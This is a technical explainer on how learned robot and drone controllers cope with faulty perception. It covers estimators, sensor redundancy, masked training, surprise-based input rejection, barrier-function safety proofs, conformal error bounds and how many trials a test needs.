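These errors also limited what Bahnam and colleagues could learn from simulation. They flew each of their policies 100 times in a simulator that varied the drone's physical properties by up to 30%. The average simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the crash rates did not. Every policy completed about 90% of its simulated flights, while the winning policy completed five of its seven real ones. The team attributes the difference to the simulator not accurately modeling the errors of the camera-based estimate.

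The team also acknowledges that its policy assumes a perfect state, whereas Swift was trained with errors fitted to recordings. MonoRace still won, so a good estimator can compensate for much of this mismatch. But a simulator without estimation errors can predict only such a drone's speed and not how often it will crash.

### Backup sensors

A machine with a second sensor can replace bad readings without a physics model. *Optimizing Sensor Redundancy in Sequential Decision-Making Problems* (Nüßlein, Zorn et al., 2024) studies sensors that may fail at the start of an episode and stay off until it ends. If a sensor fails with probability d, it and its backup both fail with probability d², so a 20% chance of failure becomes 4%. This assumes that the failures are independent, whereas two cameras on MonoRace's loose cable would probably have failed together.

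Backups add expense and weight, so the designer has to choose which sensors to duplicate. With ten sensors there are 1,024 combinations of failures, too many to test thoroughly. Nüßlein and colleagues test only the 56 cases with at most two failures and use them to estimate the value of each set of backups. A search program then looks for the best set within a cost limit. The approximation is reasonable when failures are rare, but it leaves out cases where a common cause disables three or more sensors at once.

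### Memory and short outages

A policy can also use its past readings to fill a gap. *When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested this with a two-layer model of failures. Each sensor switches between working and failed according to a two-state Markov chain, like the one for missed pedestrians. Each group of sensors also has its own chain, which represents a shared cable or power supply. A reading arrives only if both the sensor and its group are working.

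The paper proves an upper limit on the harm. Let S be the total future reward that the policy loses by choosing actions from incomplete readings, with later steps discounted by γ. With probability at least 1 − δ:

S ≤ μ + C × min{ √[2τ ln(2/δ) / (1 − γ²)] + (4/3) τ ln(2/δ), 1 / (1 − γ) }

μ ≤ P × Q / (1 − γ) × sum over sensors of (share of time failed × average size of reading)

C = P × Q × sum over sensors of (largest size of reading)

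| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The average loss |
| P | How much the policy's actions change per unit of change in the observation |
| Q | How much the future reward changes per unit of change in the action |
| Size of reading | The error caused by a failure, because a failed reading becomes zero |
| C | The largest possible loss in one step |
| τ | The *mixing time*, roughly how many steps it takes until the robot's state and the pattern of failures no longer depend on where they started |
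| Square root and the term after it | An allowance for bad luck, which grows when outages last longer |
| 1 / (1 − γ) | A cap, which assumes the largest loss at every step |

The formula supports the earlier conclusion that a policy is safer if its actions change little with the observation, but it gives only a weak numerical guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the allowance for bad luck is 37 times C at a mixing time of two steps and reaches the cap of 100 times C at about nine steps. At 50 control steps a second, nine steps take 0.18 seconds, which is less time than a walking robot typically takes to complete a stride.

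The formula also assumes that the policy uses only the current reading, so it cannot explain why memory helps. A second assumption is that failures are independent of the robot's state. A long outage changes the robot's actions and therefore its state, so this assumption is least accurate for the lasting failures that the paper is about.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues then trained policies on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, with eight random seeds per task. They compared a network without memory with six networks that use past readings. Most of the six were *recurrent*: they compress the past into a set of numbers that they update at each step. A *Transformer* instead keeps a list of recent observations and calculates how much weight to give each one.

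With all sensors working, the plain network often scored highest. When sensors failed, the standard Transformer had the highest median score on all four tasks. The plain network's score fell the most on average, especially on Hopper and Walker2d. The recurrent networks rarely did better than the plain one, and then only slightly. UniTS, a Transformer variant that first processes each sensor's history separately, did poorly throughout.

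The experiment simulated brief, labelled sensor dropout, although the paper describes the failures as persistent and calls them "sensor drift". In the settings used, a working group of sensors failed at the next step with probability 55%, and a failed group recovered with probability 90%, so outages lasted 1/0.9, or about 1.1 steps, on average. This is shorter than chance would produce. Readings were missing 39% of the time, and if each step had been an independent draw with that probability, outages would have averaged 1.6 steps. The policy also received a list of the failed sensors at every step.

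This makes the task easier for a Transformer because the missing value has nearly always arrived one or two steps earlier. Repeating the last valid reading might have helped the plain network almost as much, but the study did not test this.

Other studies use much longer outages. In one scenario of *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019), a working road sensor fails with probability 0.1% per step, and a failed one recovers with probability 0.5%. In *MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025), simulated robot arms lose the whole observation at random steps. The table compares the average outage lengths these settings imply.

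| Failure model | Share of readings missing | Average outage |
|---|---|---|
| Vogt-Lowell and colleagues | 39% | 1.1 steps |
| Noronha and Liang, half of the observations missing | 50% | 2 steps |
| Pedestrian detector in the earlier example | 10% | 5 frames |
| Traffic-signal study | 17% | 200 steps |

Noronha and Liang had more success with recurrent memory. Their policies kept 65–80% of their best performance with half the observations missing, compared with 10–30% for the alternatives. They first trained the memory to reconstruct the observations and imitate the actions in recorded demonstrations. The recurrent networks in the ICLR study trained without this step and for only a million steps, so their poor results may come from the training rather than the architecture.

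A policy can also score well with missing readings because the task hardly needs them. *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot* withheld observations from many kinds of robot policy for varying lengths of time, and found that this rarely mattered in commonly studied tasks. Sensing mattered more when the motion was partly random. In *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025), a simulated arm's success rate on a set of hard tasks was 48% when observations went missing in 35% of attempts, and 46% when they went missing in 70%. An engineer can check whether a benchmark tests memory by adding random pushes and seeing if a policy without the sensor fails.

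### Training for failed sensors

If a sensor never recovers, memory is of little use and the policy has to work with the remaining sensors. It can learn to do so if the simulator switches sensors off during training. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) introduced this idea for simulated driving under the name Sensor Dropout.

*Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust* (Skand, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to more sensors and to a real two-legged robot, Cassie. During training, the program picks a random subset of the sensors and switches off each one in it with a fixed probability. The subset never includes every sensor, so at least one always stays on. For joint sensors and similar readings, the policy also receives a *mask*, a list of ones and zeros that marks which readings are valid. Without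 the mask, a zero could mean either a failed sensor or a joint at angle zero.

The researchers disabled up to four joint sensors on Cassie's shins and tarsi (the segments below the shins). The table gives the average time in seconds that the robot took to walk 2.43 metres, which should have taken 9.7 seconds at the commanded speed.

| Failed sensors | Standard policy | Policy with masked training |
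|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| Left shin | Fell | 9.3 |
| Right shin | Fell | 9.2 |
| Left tarsus | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| Right tarsus | 13.0 | 8.1 |
| Both shins | Fell | 8.7 |
| All four | Fell | 7.7 |

Each entry is based on only two trials, but the difference between walking and falling is consistent. With all four sensors off, the robot kept its balance but tracked speed less well, walking 27% faster than commanded. None of the disabled sensors measured a joint that a motor drives directly, and losing a sensor that does would be a harder test.

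Skand and colleagues also tried predicting the missing values with a separate network that used the ten previous states. In simulation, this worked better than inserting zeros but worse than masked training. They suspect that small prediction errors move the robot into unfamiliar states, where the predictions get worse. For simulated robot arms with four image sources, masked training kept about 70–80% of the original performance when only one source remained. Masked training increased training time by 72% on average, or by 27% excluding one group of walking tasks.

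*Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) similarly found that, for a simulated four-legged robot, a model trained without masking did very well with complete data but could not reconstruct the robot's state when readings were missing.

Masked training relies on other software to have already detected the failed sensor. An encoder that stops responding is easy to detect, but one that has slipped by three degrees still sends plausible values. The mask would mark these values as valid, and the policy would use them.

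### Rejecting surprising inputs

A world model can help find the faulty sensor because it predicts what the robot should observe next. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues) measures *surprise* by how much a new observation changes the model's internal representation. The method uses this divergence to select sensors during operation, whereas DAWN penalises the same kind of divergence in its training loss.

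If the surprise is unusually high, the software recalculates it with different sensors left out and uses the combination that gives the lowest value. A full search would take twice as long with each added sensor, so the software uses a faster approximate search. The researchers also train the model with random sensors missing, because a missing sensor would otherwise raise the surprise.

Tests of the method ran in CARLA, a driving simulator, with up to five sensors affected by glare, occlusion, delay or other faults. The policy was not told which sensors were faulty, but at least one always worked. Masked training alone lost more reward as faults increased, because it provided no way to select which sensors to switch off. A policy trained with Gaussian noise did about as well as the method against Gaussian noise, the only fault included in its training.

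A robot with a single camera cannot switch to another sensor, so the software compares each image with the world model's reconstruction of it. If the error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, the software first tries a cleaned-up version of the image. If that fails too, the policy acts on the model's predictions until an acceptable image arrives. These predictions gradually become less accurate, so Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest using the time for a cautious action such as pulling over.

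The single-camera method was also applied to Cosmos, a large model that predicts video. With 75% of the input frames corrupted, rejection raised the average quality score of the predicted video from 0.755 to 0.810. The largest gain was for jitter, from 0.719 to 0.812, and the smallest for occlusion, from 0.787 to 0.810. These scores measure how good the video looks and how consistent it is, so they are only indirect evidence for control.

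A sensor can be wrong without producing surprising readings. A frozen camera is easy to predict, and a slow drift never produces a large surprise at any one step. A method that minimises surprise could also make the more dangerous mistake of switching off a sensor that is right. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, for example, only a sensor that detects them produces a surprising reading. The tests do not show how often this mistake would happen, because they added faults to the sensors but no rare events to the traffic. An engineer who uses such a method on a vehicle should at least exempt the obstacle sensors, or make the vehicle slow down whenever the software rejects one of them.

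### Estimated states or raw images

Errors in position estimates cannot affect a policy that takes no position as input. *Learning Deep Sensorimotor Policies for Vision-based Autonomous Drone Racing* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2022) compared two policies on three simulated race tracks. The state-based policy received the drone's exact state and the poses of the next two gates. The image-based policy, trained to imitate the state-based one, received camera images and the drone's velocity, orientation and acceleration, but no position.

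With exact readings, both policies completed every lap in nearly the same time. The success rate of the state-based policy collapsed quickly as simulated drift in the position estimate increased. The image-based policy was unaffected because it finds the gates in the image and does not use the position estimate.

The image-based policy is sensitive to other errors instead. The table gives the percentage of successful flights out of ten on each track.

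| Disturbance | Circle | Figure 8 | Split-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the normal brightness | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 60 blue boxes that resemble gates | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 60 random objects | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Noise of 0.12 on the other state inputs | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Noise of 0.20 on the other state inputs | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Noise of 0.28 on the other state inputs | 30 | 50 | 0 |

The visual changes did fairly little harm, but Fu and colleagues had trained the policy on image alterations chosen to prepare it for these kinds of change. They did not test corrupted frames or the long exposures of a dark hall. The noise on velocity, orientation and acceleration did more harm, even though it was independent jitter, usually the easiest error to tolerate.

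The comparison also favoured the image-based policy because the simulated drift affected only the position. On a real drone, the same odometry usually supplies the velocity and orientation too, and all three can be wrong together when it fails at high speed. The image-based policy still uses velocity and orientation. Fu and colleagues did not fly a real drone, and they proposed removing these remaining state inputs in later work.

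The real races described here are evidence for using estimated states, since both Swift and MonoRace did so. An estimator can combine camera and IMU data with known gate positions, and engineers can repair it without retraining the policy, as MonoRace's team did when the accelerometer saturated. But the method depends on landmarks at known positions, and a drone flying through an unfamiliar forest has no gates to correct its drift. There, it is safer for the policy to avoid trees using depth images and to use the estimated position only for the distant goal, as Dutta and colleagues' outdoor drone did.

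When a controller uses an estimated position, engineers can look for faults by comparing the estimate with motion capture and measuring the error in metres. An image-based policy produces no such estimate, so after a crash it is harder to tell whether the network misread the image or chose the wrong action.

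## Proving safety when the perception error has a known bound

Filters and outlier tests make large errors rarer, but they don't guarantee that a machine stays on its path. Some researchers have proved that guarantee by treating the perception module as a sensor whose error never exceeds a limit, such as 20 centimetres, and designing a controller that is safe for every error within that limit. Unlike the value-loss bound, these proofs use a model of the machine's motion, so they account for feedback. The main difficulty is finding a limit that the module's actual error never exceeds.

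### When errors and distance feed each other

A camera-based position estimate is usually most accurate near where its training images were taken. An error moves the machine away from those places, which makes the next error larger. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, worked out when these errors stop growing. They assume the machine's motion is linear and known, and that a learned *perception map* estimates part of the state, such as the position, from each image. The map and a limit on its error together form a "virtual sensor".

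1. Near a training point, the error is at most R, the error at that point, plus a slope S times the distance from it.
2. The machine's distance from the training data is at most D, the distance it would have with exact readings, plus G times the largest error.
3. Inserting the second statement into the first and solving for the error gives the limit.

error ≤ R + S × distance

distance ≤ D + G × error

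error ≤ (R + S·D) / (1 − S·G), provided that S·G is below 1

G is the largest displacement that any sequence of errors can cause, per metre of error. For the cart, G is 1 at any gain k up to 1, and the worst error is a constant bias. With k = 0.5 and one step of delay, G rises to 1.67, because an error that changes sign in time with the cart's swings displaces it further than a constant bias does.

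Suppose the error is 0.05 metres at the training points, the slope is 0.2 and the ordinary deviation is 0.3 metres. The table shows the cycle for two controllers.

| Round | G = 2: distance | G = 2: error | G = 5: distance | G = 5: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.11 m | 0.30 m | 0.11 m |
| 2 | 0.52 m | 0.15 m | 0.85 m | 0.22 m |
| 3 | 0.61 m | 0.17 m | 1.40 m | 0.33 m |
| 4 | 0.64 m | 0.18 m | 1.95 m | 0.44 m |
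| Limit | 0.67 m | 0.18 m | None | None |

For G = 2, the formula gives (0.05 + 0.06) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.18 metres. For G = 5, S·G is exactly 1 and no limit exists. (The formula printed in the theorem omits the slope in front of D and would give 0.58 metres, but the steps of the proof lead to the version above.)

The slope also has to hold over the whole distance that the machine may travel from the data, here 0.67 metres. If it holds only within a radius r, the theorem requires:

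G ≤ (1 − D/r) / (S + R/r)

At r = 0.5 metres, G can be at most 1.33, so the controller with G = 2 would no longer have a guarantee.

Dean, Matni and colleagues prove that S·G < 1 is the exact boundary for one class of systems, although worst-case conditions are often stricter than necessary. Beyond that boundary, some error function with slope S prevents the machine from returning to its target. For example, if the cart's observation error is always −x, the error has a slope of magnitude 1 and the reading x + e is always zero. The controller then never moves the cart, so every push displaces it permanently.

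The slope is an estimate. The method samples many points around each training point, takes the steepest increase in error and adds a margin in case the error rises more steeply between samples. The margin depends on an assumption about how smooth the error is. Sampling also becomes impractical in higher dimensions. Sampling a radius of 0.67 metres at a spacing of 5 centimetres takes about 180 points per training point in two dimensions and more than five million in six.

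The team tested the method in simulation, first on 64 × 64-pixel images of a blurry white circle and then on dashboard images from CARLA. In CARLA, position estimates came from visual odometry or from a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images. In both tests, the object moved like a simple mass pushed along two axes, which is much easier to control than a real car. Over 200 runs, controllers that met the condition stayed close to the training data. A standard LQG controller and a worst-case controller designed without the condition moved away from the data until perception failed.

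### Treating the estimate as exact

In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, Dean and Recht (2020) ask how much data a controller needs before it can treat the estimated position as true. Their estimator averages the positions of the training images that most resemble the current one. They again assume that the motion is linear and known, that every position produces a unique image, and that images change gradually with position. If the machine samples its surroundings evenly, one error bound holds with high probability across the whole sampled region.

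Apart from a logarithmic factor, the resulting bound on the extra cost, compared with perfect perception, shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(p + 4))

where T is the number of training images and p is the number of dimensions that affect the image. Halving the bound therefore takes about 64 times as much data when p is 2 and about 1,024 times as much when p is 6.

A small average error would not be enough for such a proof. Dean and Recht construct an example with a machine that is unstable without control. Its perception is exact throughout the training region except at one position, where the estimate is zero, as it is everywhere outside the region. The average error inside the region is still zero, because a single point has no weight in the average. But a suitable series of target positions leads the machine to the bad point, from there to the edge of the region, and then ever further away.

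Similar failures occurred in the CARLA tests without a specially constructed error. A simulated drone with a downward-facing camera learned its map from circular flights with radii of 35 metres or more. It followed an ellipse that stayed within the sampled area. When the ellipse came up to 3 metres inside the smallest training circle, the errors grew until the drone left the area. It briefly regained a good position estimate but did not recover. In a driving test, the path lay among the sampled positions, but the training data covered too few headings, and the car also lost control. A mapping program that kept adding new images to its database completed the same drive.

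### Filtering unsafe commands

The proofs above apply to linear controllers. A *control barrier function* can instead limit the commands of any policy, including a neural network. It is a number h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. For a robot driving towards a line that it must not cross, h can be the distance to the line. A filter changes the policy's command as little as necessary to satisfy:

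rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 m/s from 2 metres away and at 0.5 m/s from half a metre, so it slows down and never crosses the line. But if the measured distance is 40 centimetres too long, it can drive 40 centimetres past the line.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin to the condition for an error of up to ε:

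rate of change of h ≥ −α·h + ε × (A + B × size of command)

The filter evaluates h and its rate of change at the estimated state. A and B are bounds on how quickly the terms of the condition vary with the true state. The B term restricts strong commands, because uncertainty about the state makes their effect less certain. For the robot and the line, A is α and B is zero, so the highest permitted speed in centimetres per second is the measured distance minus ε, both in centimetres. With ε = 40 centimetres, the robot stops at a measured distance of 40 centimetres, where the true distance is between 0 and 80 centimetres.

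The theorem guarantees that the machine never leaves the safe set if the motion model and ε are correct and a permitted command always exists. It also assumes that a single measurement determines the whole state, so it does not cover the Kalman filter.

The team tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A model trained on 800 camera images estimated its position and tilt. The tilt left the safe range with the ordinary filter but stayed within it with the robust filter. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, just above the assumed limit of 0.2, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run. The team also estimated the limits on how quickly the terms vary by sampling a grid, which can miss the point where they change fastest.

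The same theory can guide where to collect training data. In a simplified model, the error is at most a constant plus σ/√n, where n is the number of training points nearby. If the constant is 0.05 metres and σ is 0.5 metres, a place where the tolerable error is 0.15 metres needs more than 25 nearby points, and one where it is 0.10 metres needs more than 100. Sampling evenly would therefore collect more data than necessary in some places and too little in others.

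If the motors are too weak to stop the machine in time, there may be no command the filter can permit. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, address this by simulating a backup manoeuvre, such as braking, from the current state. The filter permits only commands that keep this manoeuvre safe. In their simulation, a Segway travelled at 1 m/s with a constant position error of 0.4 metres. It left the safe set after 3 seconds with the ordinary filter but stayed inside with the robust one. They also used the method on a real Segway with an onboard stereo camera, and report that the experiments supported the guarantee.

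The robust condition can also be impossible to satisfy even when a safe command exists. If a robot is in the middle of a strip 60 centimetres wide and its position error could be 40 centimetres, the condition for each edge requires it to move away from that edge. The two conditions contradict each other, although standing still would be safe. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, criticise the measurement-robust method because it may fail where an ordinary barrier function works. Their own filter has a margin that the designer can choose without knowing the error limit. Small errors leave the machine in the original safe set, and larger ones let it leave by a calculable amount. For example, with a margin of 40 centimetres and an error of 50, the robot approaching the line would cross it by 10 centimetres. Their filter exists whenever an ordinary one does,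 but only if commands have no upper limit, and real motors always have one.

### Proofs for random misses

In *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine three kinds of error: Gaussian noise, a bias with a known bound, and misses that follow a Markov chain. They assume linear motion and known miss probabilities. Their theorem gives a condition under which the average squared deviation from the desired position and speed stays bounded.

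Whether the average squared deviation stays finite can depend on how long misses persist. Suppose a deviation halves in every frame with a detection and grows by 10% in every frame without one, so its square grows by a factor of 1.21 per missed frame. If a miss continues into the next frame with probability 0.8, each extra missed frame multiplies the contribution of long misses to the average by 0.8 × 1.21 = 0.97. Longer misses therefore contribute less, and the average stays finite. If a miss continues with probability 0.9, the factor is 1.09 and the average grows without limit, however rarely misses begin.

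This kind of guarantee does not rule out collisions. If the average squared deviation is 1 m² and the desired gap is 5 metres, the proof alone allows deviations large enough for a collision up to 4% of the time.

The team tested its controllers in 200 simulated car-following runs. The car ahead drove at constant speed, and the detector missed it 40% of the time. The best new controller settled at the desired distance, while the *intelligent driver model*, a standard formula for following a car, sometimes came close enough to collide. But the simulation ran at 100 steps per second, so the average miss lasted only 33 milliseconds, compared with half a second for the pedestrian detector in the earlier example.

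In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used longer misses, averaging 0.25 seconds, but left out the bias. In the hardest test, the detector missed the car ahead 43% of the time and that car's speed varied. Over 500 runs, the new controller kept the gap stable, while the intelligent driver model, a rule-based controller and a learning-based one did not. The researchers acknowledge that the miss rates and noise levels must be known in advance, although they vary with weather, traffic and light.

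In both studies, the controller also keeps a relative speed when it loses the position. That is reasonable for a car it has already been following, but in the Tempe crash the software lost the position history and the sideways speed together.

### Limits from recorded errors

*Conformal prediction* derives an error limit from recordings without assuming a particular distribution. For example, an engineer could measure the position error in 999 scenes that were not in the module's training data and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The 990th error is the 99% limit. A new error exceeds it with a probability of at most 1% if the new scene and the recorded ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

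A 1% chance per frame is too high for most machines, since at 10 frames per second it means one violation every ten seconds on average. To get a limit that covers a whole drive, the engineer can record the largest error in each drive and apply the same method to those values. This takes at least 99 drives for a 99% limit and at least 99,999 for a 99.999% limit.

*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses conformal limits to enlarge the ellipsoids that represent detected obstacles. A safety controller then avoids the enlarged ellipsoids.

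Using one error bound for all situations can make a robot needlessly cautious. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) studies robots that use cameras to follow a leader. Their perception errors are much larger near the edge of the image than in the middle, so the method calculates a separate bound for each region. Each region therefore needs enough data of its own, at least 99 examples for a 99% bound.

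Other researchers use such limits to check neural-network controllers. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, let the limit vary with the machine's state and search for the variation that gives the strongest safety guarantee. They obtained tighter guarantees than earlier methods on mountain car, a simulated task in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines these limits with *reachability analysis*, which calculates every state the machine could reach within a fixed time. The paper criticises earlier work for choosing the noise limit by hand, which cannot support a formal guarantee.

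Conformal limits may not hold after the controller changes. Dean, Matni and colleagues point out that data collected with one controller come from different situations than a new controller will encounter. The scenes are then no longer exchangeable. For a safety proof, the engineer would have to record new errors after each change, as Swift's developers did, then recalculate the limit and check that the controller is still safe within it.

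### Missed objects, new conditions and neural policies

When a detector misses an object, the error exceeds any small limit and its slope becomes very large. Suppose a detector places a car correctly at 20 metres, then loses it when the robot moves one centimetre, and the software substitutes a default distance of 50 metres. The error has jumped by 30 metres over one centimetre, a slope of 3,000, so G would have to be below 1/3,000. Conformal prediction does not solve this, because if a miss counts as an infinite error and the detector misses 10% of objects, the 99% limit is infinite.

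The method is arguably meant for quantities that always have a value, such as a car's position in its lane, and a Markov chain can describe the misses separately. This works for an object that has already been detected. The controllers in both 2025 vehicle studies switch to different settings during a miss, so they need a signal that a detection is missing. A pedestrian whom the detector has never found produces no such signal, so the controllers don't switch.

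Changes in the surroundings can make the error limit wrong even for quantities that always have a value. In the 2019 analysis, the image depends only on the machine's state, so a limit measured on a dry afternoon may be wrong on a wet night at the same position. According to the paper, the results extend to disturbances with a limited effect on the perception map, such as random pixel noise, but someone would still have to measure the effect of rain or glare. The analysis protects better against unfamiliar positions, because the condition on G is designed to keep the machine near its training data.

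For neural policies, the barrier filter is the most practical of these methods, since its proof does not depend on how the policy chooses its commands. It needs an accurate motion model and a correct error limit. Reachability analysis can include the network itself, but mountain car has only two state variables, position and speed, while a humanoid has dozens. A walking robot also changes its motion abruptly at each footfall, and the drift in its position estimate has no fixed limit. An engineer could still apply the barrier filter to one quantity that behaves simply, such as the distance to the edge of a staircase, measured directly by a depth camera. The guarantee would then cover driving or walking over that edge, but not falls from other causes.

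## Testing the controller under realistic sensing

A safety proof covers only the errors and motions in its assumptions, and most learned controllers have no proof. Their builders have to run them on bad sensor readings and count the failures. They can do most of this testing in simulation, where a fall does no damage, as long as the simulated errors match the real ones in size, duration and timing.

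### The order of the tests

The builder should first choose an acceptable failure rate, for example one fall in 100 climbs for a robot that uses stairs. Someone who picks the limit after seeing the results will be tempted to pick one that the robot meets. The tests can then follow this order:

1. Run the policy with exact readings from many starting positions. Stop if it already fails too often, because better sensing won't help. Apollo's planner, for example, failed with the standing pedestrian even when it had the exact position.
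2. Add one type of error to one channel at a time, at half, one, two and four times the size in the channel's record. Stop if the failure rate exceeds the limit at twice the measured size. The factor of two is a judgement, but errors can easily grow that much in use. The small drone's vibration doubled between hover and touchdown.
3. Deliver the same total error as jitter, as a bias and as drift. Stop if the policy copes only with the jitter.
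4. Combine errors that have a common cause, such as a hard footfall or a dark room. Stop if the failure rate exceeds the limit, or if the policy does much worse than the separate tests predict.
5. Replay errors recorded on the real machine. Stop if the policy fails clearly more often than it did with simulated errors, because the error model then lacks something important.
6. Run the real machine under supervision and change one thing at a time. Stop after any failure that nobody can explain.

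After a change to the policy, the state estimator or even the camera settings, the earlier results no longer apply and the builder should repeat the tests from the start. This takes fairly little work, since only the last step requires the real machine to move.

### Jitter, bias and drift of equal size

A fair comparison needs a common measure of size, and the root mean square of the error over an episode is a convenient one. For a target of s, the builder can use jitter with a standard deviation of s, a constant bias of s, or a drift that grows steadily from zero to √3 × s. (The mean square of a straight ramp is a third of the square of its final value.)

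Suppose a robot walks at about 1 m/s and stops when the distance it calculates by integrating its estimated speed reaches 20 metres. It updates the speed estimate 50 times a second, with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 m/s.

| Form of the speed error | Typical error in the stopping point |
|---|---|
| Jitter with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s | 6 cm |
| Constant bias of 0.1 m/s | 2 m |
| Drift from 0 to 0.17 m/s | 1.7 m |

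A test report that mentions only "a speed error of 0.1 m/s" could describe a harmless fault or one that sends the robot down a staircase.

The builder should also test sensor biases in both directions, because their effects can differ. A depth camera that overestimates the distance to a wall by 20 cm may cause a collision, while one that underestimates it by 20 cm only makes the robot stop early.

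The comparison also suggests a remedy. If jitter does most of the harm, adding some noise during training may be enough, but a harmful bias may require another source of information, such as a landmark at a known position.

For an object detector, the equivalent is to keep the share of missed frames constant and vary how long each miss lasts. With the two-state Markov chain and a miss rate of 10%, the average miss lasts 1.1, 5 or 20 frames if the probability of a new miss is 0.1, 0.022 or 0.0056 per frame, respectively. All three detectors would have the same recall on a benchmark.

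### Replay and hardware trials

To replay recorded errors, the builder subtracts the true values from the estimates in a log and adds the differences to the exact state in the simulator. The log should not be one used to fit the error model. If the errors depend on place or motion, matching them by position along the route is better than matching them by time. Otherwise, a robot that turns one second earlier than in the recording gets the errors from motion blur a second late.

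Replayed errors can't respond to the policy, so a new policy that turns faster would cause more blur than the log contains. The builder can partly check for this by feeding the logged readings to the policy without letting it control anything, and comparing its actions with those it chooses when given the true state. Large differences mark moments worth examining, but the comparison can't show whether the machine would have recovered.

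Hardware trials can begin with positions from motion capture while the onboard estimator runs in the background, as in the first flights of the racing drone Swift. Next, the policy switches to the estimator's output, on the same floor and at the same speed. The builder should dim the lights, change the floor or raise the speed only after that, and one at a time. The best way to compare two versions is to alternate between them within a session, since battery charge, temperature and the state of the floor change over a day.

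Simulated scores can't replace this step. The first version of the dancing humanoid's controller to dance unsupported earned a lower simulated reward than the version before it, and MonoRace's winning policy finished about 90% of its simulated flights but only five of seven real ones.

### How many trials are enough

Seven flights are too few to prove that the simulator was wrong, though. A drone that really completes 90% of its flights would complete five or fewer out of seven about 15% of the time.

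The calculation is simplest when nothing fails. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten successes out of ten, p is 26%. A robot that falls in one of every four climbs could complete all ten by luck. For larger n, p is close to 3/n, so getting p below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

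| Trials | Highest compatible failure rate, no failures | Highest compatible failure rate, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

After one failure, the builder needs 473 trials in total to get below 1%. If the builder fixes the fault, the earlier successes no longer count, because they came from a different system.

Six channels, four sizes and three forms of error give 72 tests. At 300 episodes each, that makes 21,600 episodes, which is easy to run in a simulator. With so many tests, some will look bad by chance, so the builder should repeat a surprising result with new random numbers before acting on it. On hardware, 300 one-minute trials take five hours plus the time to reset the robot, which is feasible for a walking robot but expensive for a drone that breaks when it crashes.

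Comparing two policies takes even more trials. To reliably detect a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%, the builder needs about 200 trials of each policy. Simulation can reduce this number because both policies can face the same scenes with the same errors. In a test of 100 scenes, for example, both policies might succeed in 80 and both fail in 10, with only the old policy succeeding in 1 and only the new one in 9. Two equally good policies would split those last ten scenes this unevenly only about 2% of the time. If each policy had instead faced its own random scenes, totals of 81 and 89 successes would be fairly weak evidence of a difference.

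These figures apply only to the tested conditions. For example, 300 climbs of one dry staircase do not put an upper limit on the controller's failure rate on a wet one.

### What reinforcement learning benchmarks inject

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released an early benchmark for such faults, the Real-World RL Suite, in 2020. It could add Gaussian noise and delays to simulated robots, and make sensors drop out or stick for a chosen number of steps. These dropouts and stuck readings could last, but they began at random, regardless of what the robot was doing, and the suite did not simulate slow sensor drift.

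Robust Gymnasium is newer but in some ways covers less. Robust Gymnasium describes its observation disruptor as representing sensor noise and time delays, but the sample code contains no delay. The code adds an error only at every nth step, with n chosen by the user, and leaves the other readings exact. The "shift" option therefore produces a real bias only when n is 1; with n = 5, it makes one reading in five wrong. Another option sends the observation and the latest rewards to a language model and asks it to alter the observation slightly. The resulting errors might depend on the robot's state, but there is no reason to expect them to resemble errors caused by a slipping foot or a blurred camera.

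Safe-control-gym, from the University of Toronto, offers more useful shapes of error. Glossop (2022) used it in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* to test four algorithms on a simulated cart that balances a pole. PPO and SAC are standard algorithms, and the other two train against an adversary that pushes the robot. Each score averages 25 runs from the same starting state.

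| Error added to the readings | Effect on the four policies |
|---|---|
| White noise | All coped fairly well |
| Step that begins early and lasts, like a bias | Failure at much smaller sizes |
| Impulse of two time steps | None, even at very large sizes |
| Sawtooth wave | All had trouble balancing the pole |
| Triangle wave | As for the sawtooth, but at smaller sizes |

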